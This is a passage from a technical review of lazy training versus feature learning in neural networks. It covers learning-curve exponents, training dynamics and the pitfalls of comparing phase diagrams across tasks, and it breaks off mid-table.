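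The number of recoverable features is about (P/d)^(1/(2b)), and each one contributes about d/P to the error. The total falls as P^(−(1−1/(2b))) until all the features have been learned, and as 1/P after that. The first exponent is the same as in the optimal rate of the quadratic model, with b in place of γ.

Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary networks with the Adam optimiser to imitate a teacher of 100 neurons on 200 inputs. At 40,000 examples, a narrower student had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. Students whose width was close to the predicted number of recoverable features followed the optimal exponents, except for the weakest 5% or so of features, which they never learned even with plenty of data. Researchers could therefore use the calculated width to choose a network's size if they knew b for a real task.

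The calculation is not rigorous, and its main numerical check is partly circular because the simulations of the optimal learner started with the recoverable features already set to their true values. These simulations confirm the predicted errors and overlaps but do not test how many features are recoverable.

The jumps also depend on the activation function. The derivation requires an activation with no quadratic component, such as tanh. For a single feature, Nguyen and Barbier found a continuous transition when the activation is |x| and no transition for max(0, x), which most of the experimental maps used. They expect the power laws to hold for such activations, but not the discontinuous steps.

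### Learning features first and overfitting later

The quadratic and teacher-student diagrams describe the end of learning and ignore how a network gets there. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated the whole course of training for networks of the form

$$f(x)=\frac1h\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

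The labels depend on one hidden direction of the input, plus noise, and P/(hd) stays fixed as the network grows. All the output weights start at the same value a. Setting a to 1 gives the mean-field scaling, and setting it to √h gives the lazy scaling, so a corresponds to the rescaled output scale α√h. Unlike the output scale in the experimental maps, a also changes during training.

Training from a = 1 has three stages. In the first, which lasts for a time of order one, the network learns the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together. The training error then declines slowly for a long time while the test error hardly changes. After a time proportional to h, the network begins to fit the noise. Its training error goes to zero, and its test error rises to that of a kernel method that has no information about the hidden direction. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning".

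Overfitting comes late because the output weights must first grow. To fit noise of standard deviation τ, a network of this kind needs an average output weight of at least τ√(P/d), up to a constant. Since P/d is proportional to h, the average weight must grow from one to order √h, which takes gradient descent a time of order h. Wider networks therefore overfit later, and by then a has reached the size that the lazy scaling would have given it at the start.

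A network that starts at a = γ₀√h first learns the best linear approximation to the target, in a time of order 1/h, as kernel theory predicts. Its first-layer weights then move by an amount of order one, which would count as feature learning by most measures, but they move at right angles to the hidden direction. The training error falls, but the test error does not change. If γ₀ exceeds a critical value, the training error reaches zero at this stage. Otherwise it stays at a positive value until the output weights have grown, which again takes a time of order h.

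These results come from a version of the problem that replaces the fitting errors with Gaussian random functions. Montanari and Urbani compared the predicted curves with those of real two-layer networks trained on 200-dimensional inputs and found that they agreed well. They also proved a lower bound on the time at which overfitting begins.

A network's position on the maps can therefore shift while it trains. A network that starts on the feature-learning side and trains to zero loss on noisy labels may end with the same error as a lazy network. The original image experiments also trained networks until they fitted every label, but their labels were nearly clean, so this result does not conflict with the advantages of feature learning that they measured.

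The order can also be reversed. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) shows that diagonal networks with large initial weights behave like a linear model at first and enter the rich regime later.

### Sharp lines and gradual changes

Sharp lines in calculated diagrams have several origins, and only some of the lines should be visible in trained networks. Many are corners between two power laws. On the slice with P = d^1.5, the exponent changes abruptly at ρ = 0.2, but the error is roughly the sum of two smooth terms. At d = 10,000 and Δ = 1, these are h^(−1.5)/1.5 from the missed directions and h/100 from the fitted noise. Their sum is 0.16 at a width of h = 3, 0.11 at 6 and 0.14 at 12. An experimenter would see a shallow dip, because the corner appears only when exponents are plotted in the limit of infinite d.

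Other transitions are sharp because some quantity is exactly zero on one side. Examples are the training loss at the fitting threshold and the overlap with a feature, which is zero until there is enough data to learn the feature. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, saw the overlap behave this way in networks of 512 neurons that learned a parity, the product of a few inputs that are each +1 or −1. In their theory, each neuron responds to the average behaviour of the others. Below a critical training set size, no neurons align with the target in the only stable solution. Above that size, this solution becomes unstable and the alignment rises abruptly. In the corresponding infinite-width kernel limit, the alignment rises smoothly from the start.

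The simple theory predicted roughly where the transition lies but far too little improvement after it. Göring and colleagues traced the shortfall to competition between neurons. Neurons that happen to align with the relevant inputs get larger updates, and as they reduce the remaining error, the others receive a weaker signal and stay near their initial weights. When the weights on each input were given their own variance, the theory matched the measured learning curves.

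Their networks used max(0, z) neurons, for which Nguyen and Barbier found no transition in the single-feature problem. Whether a transition occurs probably depends on the target. A max(0, x) target has a linear part that hints at the right direction from the first few examples, while a parity of several inputs gives no such hint. Image labels presumably contain many partial hints. Even if each feature were learned in a jump, a task with thousands of features of different strengths would have thousands of small steps, whose sum would look like a smooth power law.

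None of these mechanisms applies to the boundary between lazy training and feature learning, which is gradual at any finite width because the movement of the neurons' inputs never reaches zero. At infinite width the boundary is sharp. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) shows that at the mean-field scaling, a few directions of the hidden layer adapt to the data while the rest stay lazy. The paper proves that an infinitely wide network of this kind can learn a family of targets from a polynomial number of examples exactly when a network of polynomial width can. Infinite width therefore adds no learning ability at that scaling, although a polynomial factor can still be large at the widths people train.

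## Why feature learning wins on some tasks and loses on others

On real images, which regime has the lower error depends on both the architecture and the data. Geiger and colleagues compared the two regimes on several image collections, using 10,000 training images from each and splitting the classes at random into two groups.

| Architecture | Images | Training | Lower test error |
|---|---|---|---|
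| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 or 9 hidden layers | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | Small photographs (CIFAR10) | Gradient flow or Adam | Lazy with both |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | Digits reduced to 10 components | Gradient flow | Feature learning, very narrowly |
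| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Small photographs (CIFAR10) | Adam | Feature learning |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Adam | Unclear, with the best results in a narrow range of intermediate α |

The convolutional networks used Adam, unlike most of the others, but the optimiser does not explain why they did better with feature learning. Fully connected networks trained with Adam on the same photographs still did better in the lazy regime. Random initialisation does not explain the lazy regime's advantage, because lazy networks stayed ahead on the clothing images after the experimenters averaged 20 networks.

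### Labels that ignore most of the input

Feature learning helps most when the labels depend on only a few directions of the input. The simplest such task is the stripe model from *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues, 2020). The inputs are random Gaussian points in d dimensions. The label is −1 if the first coordinate lies between −0.3 and about 1.19, and +1 otherwise, so the two classes are equally common. The other d − 1 coordinates do not affect the label.

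The networks have one hidden layer of 10,000 max(0, z) neurons. When the output scale is very small, the output stays close to zero for a long time, so every training example keeps pushing on the weights with the same strength. The input weights w of a neuron with output weight v then change at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{v}{P}\sum_{\mu\,\text{active}} y_\mu x_\mu ,$$

where the sum runs over the examples that activate the neuron. Along the first coordinate, this average has a definite value because the label depends on that coordinate. Along an irrelevant coordinate, the terms have random signs once the neuron has begun to align, and their average is only of order 1/√P. The weights grow exponentially, but those on irrelevant coordinates remain smaller by a factor of about √P. With 10,000 examples, the network becomes roughly a hundred times more sensitive to the informative direction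 than to any other.

This alignment takes a time proportional to log P, while the output stays small for a time proportional to log(1/α). Larger training sets therefore need a smaller output scale for the alignment to reach full strength. Paccolat and colleagues set the rescaled output scale to 10⁻⁶, far into the feature-learning regime.

In a lazy network, the weights keep pointing in all directions, and the NTK treats all coordinates alike. Earlier work on kernels by the same group had shown that shrinking the irrelevant coordinates by a factor Λ multiplies the error of a kernel method by Λ to the power −2(d − 1)/(3d − 2). Setting Λ to √P adds (d − 1)/(3d − 2) to the learning-curve exponent:

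$$\beta_{\text{lazy}}=\frac{d}{3d-2},\qquad \beta_{\text{feature}}=\frac{2d-1}{3d-2}.$$

For d = 10, with nine irrelevant directions, the exponents are 10/28 ≈ 0.36 for a lazy network and 19/28 ≈ 0.68 for a feature-learning network. To halve its error, the lazy network needs about seven times as much data, while the feature-learning network needs about 2.8 times as much.

With two or more informative directions, the benefit is smaller. If d⊥ is the number of irrelevant directions, then

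$$\beta_{\text{feature}}=\frac{d+d_\perp/2}{3d-2},$$

which is 0.50 for d = 10 and d⊥ = 8. In the review that contains the 2020 diagrams, Geiger and colleagues printed only this second formula, without its condition. Applied to the stripe model with d = 10, it would give 0.52, which is too low.

The exponents come from scaling arguments, not proofs, but they matched experiments on stripes in 5 and 10 dimensions and on a cylindrical boundary in three dimensions, where two directions matter and the predicted exponents are 0.43 for lazy training and 0.50 for feature learning. To test the mechanism directly, Paccolat and colleagues measured how strongly the feature-learning networks had aligned, shrank the irrelevant coordinates of the data by that factor, and trained lazy networks on the result. These lazy networks did almost as well as the feature-learning ones did on the original data, so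 nearly all of the advantage on this task comes from ignoring the irrelevant coordinates.

### Smooth targets and sparse features

Feature learning can hurt when the target varies smoothly in every direction, because it concentrates the network on only a few. An extreme case is a target that equals one everywhere on a circle. A network without biases can represent this constant if its neurons point evenly in all directions, as they do in a lazy network. If feature learning leaves only a few neurons active, each adds a kink, and the network's output is bumpy between the training points.

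*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) showed that feature learning produces this second kind of solution. In the mean-field limit, training a network with one hidden layer and very small weight decay selects, among the functions that fit the data, the one with the smallest total size of output weights. As with the LASSO, this penalty leaves few nonzero terms. The trained network uses at most P distinct neuron directions, even if it is infinitely wide. Very small initial weights had the same effect in experiments without weight decay.

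The cost in accuracy depends on the smoothness of the target. Suppose that the inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions and that the part of the target made of ripples with frequency above k has squared size k^(−2s). A larger s means a smoother target. With P examples, the typical spacing between neighbours is P^(−1/(d−1)), so a network can reproduce ripples only up to a frequency of about k_c = P^(1/(d−1)). Its mean squared error is

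$$E\sim k_c^{-2s}+k_c^{-q},\qquad q=\begin{cases}2d&\text{lazy}\\ d+2&\text{feature learning.}\end{cases}$$

The term with s is the fine detail that the network misses, and the term with q is the false detail that it adds. A feature-learning network adds more because each max(0, z) neuron has a crease along a whole plane through the input space, whereas the NTK has a sharp point only at each training input and the point opposite it. For large P, the more slowly falling term dominates, so the exponents are

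$$\beta_{\text{lazy}}=\frac{\min(2d,\,2s)}{d-1},\qquad \beta_{\text{feature}}=\frac{\min(d+2,\,2s)}{d-1}.$$

For d = 5 and s = 5, the exponent is 2.5 for a lazy network and 1.75 for a feature-learning network, so ten times as much data reduces their errors by factors of about 320 and 56. If the target is rough, both networks are limited by the detail they miss. With s = 2, for example, both exponents equal one. In two dimensions the exponents are equal for every s, because a crease on a circle is a point. These exponents describe squared error, so they are not comparable with those of the stripe model, which describe the fraction of misclassified points.

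Petrini and colleagues confirmed the predictions for constant targets in two, three and five dimensions and for random targets of varying smoothness. The derivation is only partly exact and assumes max(0, z) neurons. With smoother activation functions, they expect feature learning to still do worse on smooth targets, but the difference would be in the constant in front of the power law instead of the exponent.

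### Why images divide the architectures

Image classification resembles both models. The pixels at the edges are often irrelevant, which should favour feature learning. But the class of an image also stays the same under a great many slight stretches and bends. A fully connected network with few distinct neuron directions cannot easily represent a function that stays constant under all of them.

To test this explanation, Petrini and colleagues trained very wide fully connected networks on digits, clothing and photographs. Lazy networks had lower errors on all three. The experimenters then measured how strongly each network f reacts to small deformations, relative to random noise of the same size:

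$$R=\frac{\bigl\langle (f(\tau x)-f(x))^2\bigr\rangle}{\bigl\langle (f(x+\eta)-f(x))^2\bigr\rangle}.$$

Here τx is an image deformed so that its pixels move by about one pixel on average, and η is the noise. A low R means the network has learned to ignore deformations in particular. Lazy networks had a consistently lower R across training set sizes and datasets. Feature-learning networks learned to ignore pixels at the edges, but this gain was too small to make up for their greater sensitivity to deformations.

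The evidence is a correlation, and no experiment has made a feature-learning network insensitive to deformations while leaving everything else unchanged. Sensitivity to deformations also doesn't explain the results on the reduced digits. Keeping only ten components of each image removes most of its fine detail and may remove most of the lazy network's advantage, but neither group tested this.

Convolutional networks do the opposite and become less sensitive to deformations as they learn features. Petrini and colleagues could not explain why. Applying the same small filters everywhere, as the architecture does, does not seem to be enough, because many of the best convolutional networks are not stable under deformations before training.

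*Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) offers a partial explanation for networks with one hidden layer, in a limit where width and training set size grow together. It breaks the kernel of a convolutional network into pieces, each comparing one patch of an image with another. Training gives every pair of patches its own weight, depending on how well that piece of the kernel matches the labels, so the network can learn which parts of an image matter. This selective weighting requires local connections and filters shared across patches. In the corresponding fully connected network, training only multiplies the whole kernel by one number. That result cannot hold at every output scale, since fully connected networks did learn a direction in the stripe model.

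### When the better regime changes with training set size

If two learning curves have different exponents, the ratio between their errors keeps changing as the training set grows. In the stripe model with d = 10, the error of feature-learning networks relative to lazy ones falls as P^(−0.32), where P is the number of training examples. If feature learning had twice the lazy error at P = 100, the curves would cross at about P = 860, and by P = 10,000 feature learning would have less than half the lazy error. Phase diagrams made at P = 100 and P = 10,000 would therefore show opposite winners on the same task. For the smooth targets of Petrini and colleagues, the lazy network catches up instead. The crossing can also require far more data than any real dataset contains, since overcoming a twofold disadvantage takes about a million times more data if the exponents differ by only 0.05.

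The learning curves of the two regimes need not cross within the measured range. Paccolat and colleagues trained a network with 16 convolutional layers to tell odd digits from even ones at a series of training set sizes, and feature learning had the lower error at every size. Error fell as a power of training set size, with an exponent of about 1/2 for feature learning and about 1/3 in the lazy regime. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the ratio of lazy error to feature-learning error by about 1.5.

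They also found signs of the stripe mechanism in this network. Before training, none of the ten leading eigenvectors of the NTK was closely related to the labels. After training, the first eigenvector accounted for most of the overlap with the labels. When they froze the final kernel and trained it on a fresh set of digits, it performed as well as the network, and slightly better at the largest size, though the kernel had by then drawn on two training sets instead of one.

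In more recent experiments, feature learning gave a large advantage only once the training set was big enough. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared networks with regression using their NTKs. On staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where learning each term makes the next one easier to find, fully connected networks and their kernels had similar errors up to about 1,000 examples. Beyond that, the networks' errors were lower by orders of magnitude. For a wide residual network on small photographs, the two error curves stayed close until about 10,000 examples. Geiger and colleagues compared the regimes at that size, so their results for photographs may not hold for larger training sets.

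### Hard tasks and easy tasks

The stripe and sphere models describe particular kinds of target. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) gives a more general theory of when feature learning improves an exponent. It measures a task's difficulty by how well the target suits the initial infinite-width NTK. If the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's components along its eigenfunctions decay as power laws, the loss of a lazy network falls with training time t as t^(−r). Tasks with r above one are easy, in the sense that the kernel can represent the target with coefficients of finite total size. Tasks with r below one are hard, as most real datasets seem to be.

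In their model, a two-layer linear network acting on the kernel's eigenfunctions, feature learning makes the kernel grow as long as errors remain. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), with χ below one, the kernel grows by a factor of order t^(1−χ). A larger kernel learns proportionally faster, so by time t the network has got as far as a lazy network would in a time of order t^(2−χ). The two descriptions of the loss have to agree:

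$$t^{-\chi}\sim\left(t^{\,2-\chi}\right)^{-r}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \chi=\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

Feature learning raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67 on a task with r = 0.5, and from 0.1 to 0.18 on a task with r = 0.1, which almost doubles it. The gain disappears at r = 1. On easier tasks, the kernel stops growing, and feature learning can lower the loss by a constant factor but does not change the exponent. It also does not change the exponent for how the final loss falls with model size.

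Bordelon and colleagues checked the formula on depth-four networks learning functions on a circle, where they could set r by changing either the target or the activation function. The formula predicted the measured exponents very accurately. It also fitted convolutional networks trained on a million generated digits. On five million generated colour pictures, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster than predicted, perhaps because real networks can create features that are not combinations of their initial ones.

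In this theory, feature learning never worsens an exponent, which seems to contradict the result for smooth targets. The main reason is that Bordelon and colleagues mostly considered single-pass training, which avoids overfitting to particular examples, whereas Petrini and colleagues had the network fit a fixed training set exactly. The exponent χ therefore measures how fast a network learns from a stream of data, and need not equal the β of a learning curve in which each network trains to the end on P examples.

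*Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that more layers can further improve the exponent for linear networks on hard tasks with the ordinary squared loss, although a 2025 analysis had predicted that they would not. The gain comes from how fast the network's output grows. With time rescaled to remove this effect, all depths have the same exponent.

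### Whether more feature learning means better predictions

In the stripe model, the experiment with compressed data shows what feature learning contributes. On real data, the evidence is mostly weak correlations between how much a network's features changed and how well it predicts. Göring and colleagues propose separating the strength of feature learning from its quality, which they define as the test error of NTK regression minus that of the network. They trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones, from which nothing useful can be learned. For convolutional networks on photographs, the NTK changed by about the same amount in both cases. For staircase functions, it changed more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the output by 100 removed this difference and hardly affected the test error.

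Part of this result may be due to their measure, centred kernel alignment, which had also barely responded in the polynomial experiments of 2022.

A fair comparison also has to give the lazy method its best settings. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) does this for a single feature-learning step. It counts the step as an advantage only if the estimator's lowest error with the step, over all step sizes and regularisation strengths, is below the same estimator's lowest error without it. Only some combinations of data and noise meet this criterion. The paper finds that conditions that guarantee a benefit near zero regularisation also guarantee one after full tuning.

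Feature learning can matter more when test inputs differ from training inputs. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, from continuous inputs. One region of the inputs was left out of training, and only the feature-learning networks gave correct answers there. They had learned to ignore irrelevant variation, while the lazy networks had spread the inputs randomly through a high-dimensional space. Test error measured only in the training regions might not have revealed this difference.

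Even where some feature learning helps, the strongest setting is often not the best. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) trained standard convolutional networks on photographs in 100 classes, varying the output scale and the learning rate. They compared only networks that had reached at least 99% accuracy on the training set. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate output scale in every architecture. In one architecture, dividing the output by 16 raised the best accuracy from 53.6% to 59.8%, but dividing by much more lowered it again. Longer training did not help, because the networks had already passed their best point.

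Using generated pictures of dogs, for which they could set the number of independent ways in which the pictures varied, Yeom and colleagues showed that the gain from choosing the right output scale grew with task difficulty. They explain the optimum with a two-layer network that separates two Gaussian clouds. The network overfits if feature learning is too weak, while overly strong feature learning aligns the neurons too closely with directions that depend on the particular training sample before the loss has fallen much.

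Single-pass training shows no lasting penalty, which is consistent with the network continually receiving new examples instead of depending on one fixed sample. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that intermediate regimes can also be best when a network that has learned one task is then trained on another, depending on how the tasks are set up.

Lazy training becomes more favourable if the network must also remain good at the old task. *The Importance of Being Lazy* found in its experiments that forgetting was low and nearly constant up to a critical strength of feature learning. Beyond that strength, the features changed much more and forgetting increased.

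## Mistakes in comparing diagrams from different tasks

The better regime depends on the task, but diagrams from different tasks also differ in their axes, error measures and datasets. Any of these choices can create an apparent difference between tasks or hide a real one. The closest published guidance concerns scaling laws, the fitted curves that predict a large model's loss from smaller ones. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 45 stated a quantified law but only 19 supplied analysis code. They proposed a reporting checklist, much of which also applies to phase diagrams.

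### Converting the output-scale axis

Different papers use α for different quantities, and some axes run in the opposite direction. All of these quantities can be converted to the rescaled output scale α√h.

| Quantity on the axis | Where it appears | Value of α√h |
|---|---|---|
| Output multiplier α | Clothing experiments of 2019, photograph experiments of 2022 | α√h |
| Rescaled multiplier | Width diagrams of 2020 | The axis value itself |
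| α = σ^L, from a factor σ in each of L layers | Polynomial experiments of 2022 | σ^L √h |
| Feature-learning strength γ | Learning-rate maps of 2024 | 1/γ |

In the polynomial experiments, Atanasov and colleagues put the factor σ in front of every layer. Because max(0, σz) equals σ times max(0, z), these factors together multiply the output by σ^L. The network is therefore the same function of its weights as one with a single multiplier α = σ^L. This equality fails for tanh neurons, which need an explicit multiplier.

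The lazy boundary looks flatter on a map with σ on the axis instead of α. The boundary lies at α of about h^(−1/2), and therefore at σ of about h^(−1/(2L)). As width increases from 100 to 10,000, the boundary falls tenfold in α but only 2.2-fold in σ for a network with three weight matrices, and 1.8-fold for one with four. A reader could easily mistake the flatter line for evidence that width matters less.

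Depth also needs converting, because Geiger and colleagues count hidden layers, whereas Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues count weight matrices. A network of depth three has four weight matrices under the first convention and three under the second.

Label size also shifts the axis. With squared error, the quantity to match is α√h divided by the root-mean-square label, which is one for labels of ±1 and for the normalised polynomials. In a ten-class task with one-hot labels, the root-mean-square label of each output is √0.1, or about 0.32, so an α√h of 1 corresponds to about 3 on a two-class map.

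Even a correctly converted α is misleading if width varies along the other axis, because wider networks are then lazier. The polynomial networks at α = 0.1 had widths from 30 to 2,150. The following values are a calculation from those settings, not a result in the paper:

$$0.1\times\sqrt{30}\approx0.5,\qquad 0.1\times\sqrt{2{,}150}\approx4.6.$$

Sweeping over width at this value of α multiplies α√h by 8.5, while raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 at fixed width multiplies it by 5. The widest network at α = 0.1 is therefore lazier than the narrowest at α = 0.5, whose α√h is 2.7.

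Plotting α√h solves this problem, and the coinciding curves of Geiger and colleagues support doing so for fully connected networks. An existing grid can often still be used to compare widths by choosing pairs of points with similar α√h. For example, α√h is 4.6 for the network of width 2,150 at α = 0.1 and 5.5 for the network of width 30 at α = 1. Their widths differ by a factor of 72 but their α√h by only 18%, so comparing them is close to a pure test of width.

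### Putting errors on a common footing

The colours on the 2020 diagrams of Geiger, Petrini and Wyart show an ensemble's error rate, while those on the main 2022 map show the squared error of individual networks.

An error rate and a squared error can give different exponents for the same network. Suppose the sign of a smooth function decides the class, and a network's output typically misses this function by δ. Its squared error is then δ². It misclassifies only inputs where the function is within about δ of zero, and their share is proportional to δ. If the squared error falls as 1/P, the error rate falls as 1/√P, so β is 1 for the squared error and 0.5 for the error rate. This relation can fail for a network trained on labels of ±1, which need not approximate any smooth function. Calculating both errors from the stored predictions is safer than converting one into the other.

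The error of a trivial predictor gives a baseline. Random guessing gets 50% of examples wrong with two balanced classes and 90% with ten, so a test error of 20% is 40% of the baseline on the first task and 22% on the second. For squared error, the baseline is the variance of the target.

Confusing individual error with ensemble error can produce an apparent effect of depth that is mostly noise. Geiger and colleagues compared networks with three and nine hidden layers on pictures of clothing. The deeper networks had higher individual errors, but depth had very little effect on the ensemble error. Comparing a map of individual errors for the deep networks with a map of ensemble errors for the shallow ones would greatly exaggerate how much depth increases error.

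Ensembles of different sizes can be compared after a small correction. For squared error, let E₁ be the average error of individual networks and Eₙ the error of an ensemble of n. The noise from initialisation contributes V to E₁ and V/n to Eₙ, so the error B of an unlimited ensemble is

$$B=\frac{nE_n-E_1}{n-1}.$$

With E₁ = 0.10 and an error of 0.03 for 20 networks, B is about 0.026. B still includes the bias that Vyas and colleagues measured in narrow networks, so it cannot be used as the error of an infinitely wide network.

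#### Rescaling curves before overlaying them

Rescaling can also hide a real difference between tasks, so the two-number adjustment that Geiger and colleagues used to locate the lazy boundary would be a poor way to compare them. If every error curve were rescaled to run from zero to one, the 70% gap between the regimes for convolutional networks on digits would look no larger than the 2% gap for fully connected networks on reduced digits.

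Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, used a stricter procedure. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and chess games, as well as fully connected networks on an artificial task. For each model they plotted

$$\ell(x)=\frac{L(xt^\star)-L_0}{L(t^\star)-L_0},$$

where L is the test loss, t* is the length of training chosen for that size of model, and x is the fraction of training completed. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, estimated once for the whole family of models. The loss at the end of training sets the scale, so nothing is left to adjust for individual curves.

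The normalised curves for different sizes nearly coincided. To judge the match, Qiu and colleagues compared the spread between sizes with the spread between random seeds. The two spreads were similar at a constant learning rate. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the normalised curves differed less between sizes late in training than the original losses did between seeds.

The match depends on an accurate L₀, and it broke in the experiments when L₀ was moved far from its fitted value. Qiu and colleagues explain this by modelling the loss as L₀ plus a power of training time plus a power of model size. If training time grows with model size at the right rate, both powers shrink in the same proportion, and model size cancels from the ratio. An error in L₀ adds a constant that does not shrink with them, so the cancellation fails.

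The method also detects differences that don't show up in final losses. Fully connected networks that used the same learning rate at every width had visibly different normalised curves, even at small sizes where their final losses were almost the same as those of networks with properly scaled learning rates. *Universal scaling law* (2026) notes that the match requires a fixed ratio of training data to parameters, and that earlier work had no principled way to preserve it as models grow. It proposes making the learning rate and weight decay inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training steps.

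These tests concern loss curves during training. A similar check, proposed here for phase diagrams, would divide each error by the kernel limit's error for the same task and training set size, with no other adjustable parameters, and then compare the spread across widths with the spread across seeds.

#### Colour scales

Atanasov and colleagues used one colour scale for all their maps of width against α with the same polynomial degree, so readers can compare maps for different training set sizes by eye, but not maps for different degrees. If each map's colours are stretched to fit its own range of errors, a map with errors from 0.010 to 0.012 looks as varied as one with errors from 0.001 to 1. Plotting the logarithm of the ratio of the network's error to the kernel limit's error would allow one scale for all tasks, with zero meaning that the two do equally well.

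### Different tasks from the same pictures

Two phase diagrams for the same dataset may show different tasks. Geiger and colleagues randomly divided the ten classes of small photographs into two groups of five, which can be done in 126 ways. Atanasov and colleagues separated cats, deer, dogs and horses from aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries, and left out birds and frogs. In a random grouping, a dog and a lorry may share a label while a dog and a cat do not, so the network may have to rely on finer distinctions.

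The fully connected networks did better with lazy training on randomly grouped classes, while the residual networks did better with feature learning on meaningful groups. This comparison cannot show that architecture caused the reversal, because the grouping also changed. The convolutional networks of Geiger and colleagues are better evidence for an effect of architecture, since they also trained on randomly grouped classes and still did better with feature learning. Geiger and colleagues suggested repeating the work with meaningful categories. Training on several random groupings as well would show how much the result depends on the particular grouping used.

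Reducing the images to a few principal components can also reverse the result, as it narrowly did for fully connected networks on digits. The network's depth may also have changed, because the paper's table lists three hidden layers for the full images and five for the reduced ones, although the text describes the same network for both.

Geiger, Petrini and Wyart say that the reduction in their 2020 diagrams does not change the general shape of the boundaries, but the reversal on digits suggests that the reduction can change which side of the boundary has the lower error.

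The number of components also affects the width at which the threshold appears. A network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons has about 620 weights with 10 inputs, as for the digits in 2020, and 1,020 with 30 inputs, as for the photographs. If both tasks needed the same number of weights, the threshold for the photographs would lie at a smaller width. Thresholds from different tasks are therefore easier to compare by number of parameters than by width.

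### Measuring training set size by difficulty

The same number of examples can be plenty for one task and too few for another. In the polynomial experiments, the kernel limit treats all ten input directions alike, so it has to distinguish the target from every other polynomial of the same degree. This takes roughly as many examples as there are independent polynomials of that degree.

| Degree of the target | Independent polynomials of that degree | Examples per polynomial at P = 300 |
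|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 54 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 210 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 660 | 0.45 |

At P = 300, the kernel has ample data for the linear target but too little for the quartic one. If feature learning helps only over a middle range of training set sizes, and that range shifts with the target's degree, a comparison at P = 300 could wrongly suggest that feature learning helps with some degrees and not others.

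One way to match the stages is to rescale the training set size P using each task's kernel learning curve. The experimenter finds the size P₀ at which the kernel limit's squared error falls to a fixed fraction of the target's variance, such as 40%, and plots P/P₀ instead of P. The kernel should come from the same architecture for every task, because P₀ also depends on the architecture.

A single P₀ is not enough for some targets. Atanasov and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of a linear and a cubic polynomial in 25 dimensions, and the kernel's error on the mixture was the weighted sum of its errors on the two parts. The error curve for such a mixture can fall in two stages, and P₀ can lie in either stage, depending on the chosen share. Printing the whole kernel curve beside the map is better in these cases.

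The alternative unit is P½, the training set size at which half the error comes from random initialisation. It suits comparisons of how much ensembling helps. But P½ depends on width and output scale, so rescaling by it puts the onset of noise at one in every row, and the diagram can no longer show whether feature learning delays that onset. Both units are proposals, and no published phase diagram has been used to test whether they make diagrams from different tasks agree.

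### Boundaries, gaps and missing runs

Many boundaries depend on a threshold that the experimenter chose. The definition of P½ uses a share of one half, but a quarter would be just as reasonable. With an error of c₁P^(−β) + c₂/h, the share due to noise reaches s at

$$P_s=P_{1/2}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Changing the share that defines the boundary from a half to a quarter moves the boundary to 58% of P½ on a task where β is 2, but to 11% of P½ on a task where β is 0.5.

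The lazy boundary also depends on the task. Atanasov and colleagues found that networks learning a linear polynomial became lazy at smaller α than networks learning a harder one, and that deeper networks left the lazy regime more easily at a given α. A boundary measured on one task therefore may not hold for another. The 2020 diagrams include dashed lines for other ratios of kernel change, which show how much the boundary's position depends on the ratio chosen.

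Smooth colouring can hide a coarse grid. The 2022 map of P against α has only five output scales, with none between 1 and 10. That gap covers 43% of the range of α on a logarithmic scale, and every colour inside it is interpolated. The crosses on the error map show the gap, but the accompanying maps of ensembling and kernel alignment have no crosses.

Grid spacing also limits the precision of exponents. Neighbouring training set sizes in the polynomial experiments differ by a factor of about 1.5. If P½ grows as √h, it rises by a factor of 8.5 between widths of 30 and 2,150, or about five grid steps. Errors of half a step in opposite directions at the two ends would change the exponent from 0.5 to about 0.4 or 0.6. Interpolation can reduce these errors when the curves are smooth, but a paper should still give the exponent's uncertainty.

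Discarded runs are harder to correct for. Suppose 100 of the 400 networks at one grid point are dropped because they did not converge, and the remaining 300 have an average error of 0.02. If the dropped networks would have had an average error of 0.10, the true average is 0.04. When runs are discarded often on one task and rarely on another, the first task looks easier than it is. A map of the number of surviving runs would show readers where this could be a problem, and filling in a pessimistic error for the missing runs would give an upper bound on the average.

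### Exponents from short ranges

The fitted exponent of a learning curve depends on the range of training set sizes used for the fit and on whether the curve levels off. For example, two networks whose error, apart from noise, is exactly P^(−0.5) can have different average slopes between 100 and 10,000 examples if noise makes one curve level off.

| Constant error from noise | Error at P = 100 | Error at P = 10,000 | Apparent β |
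|---|---|---|---|
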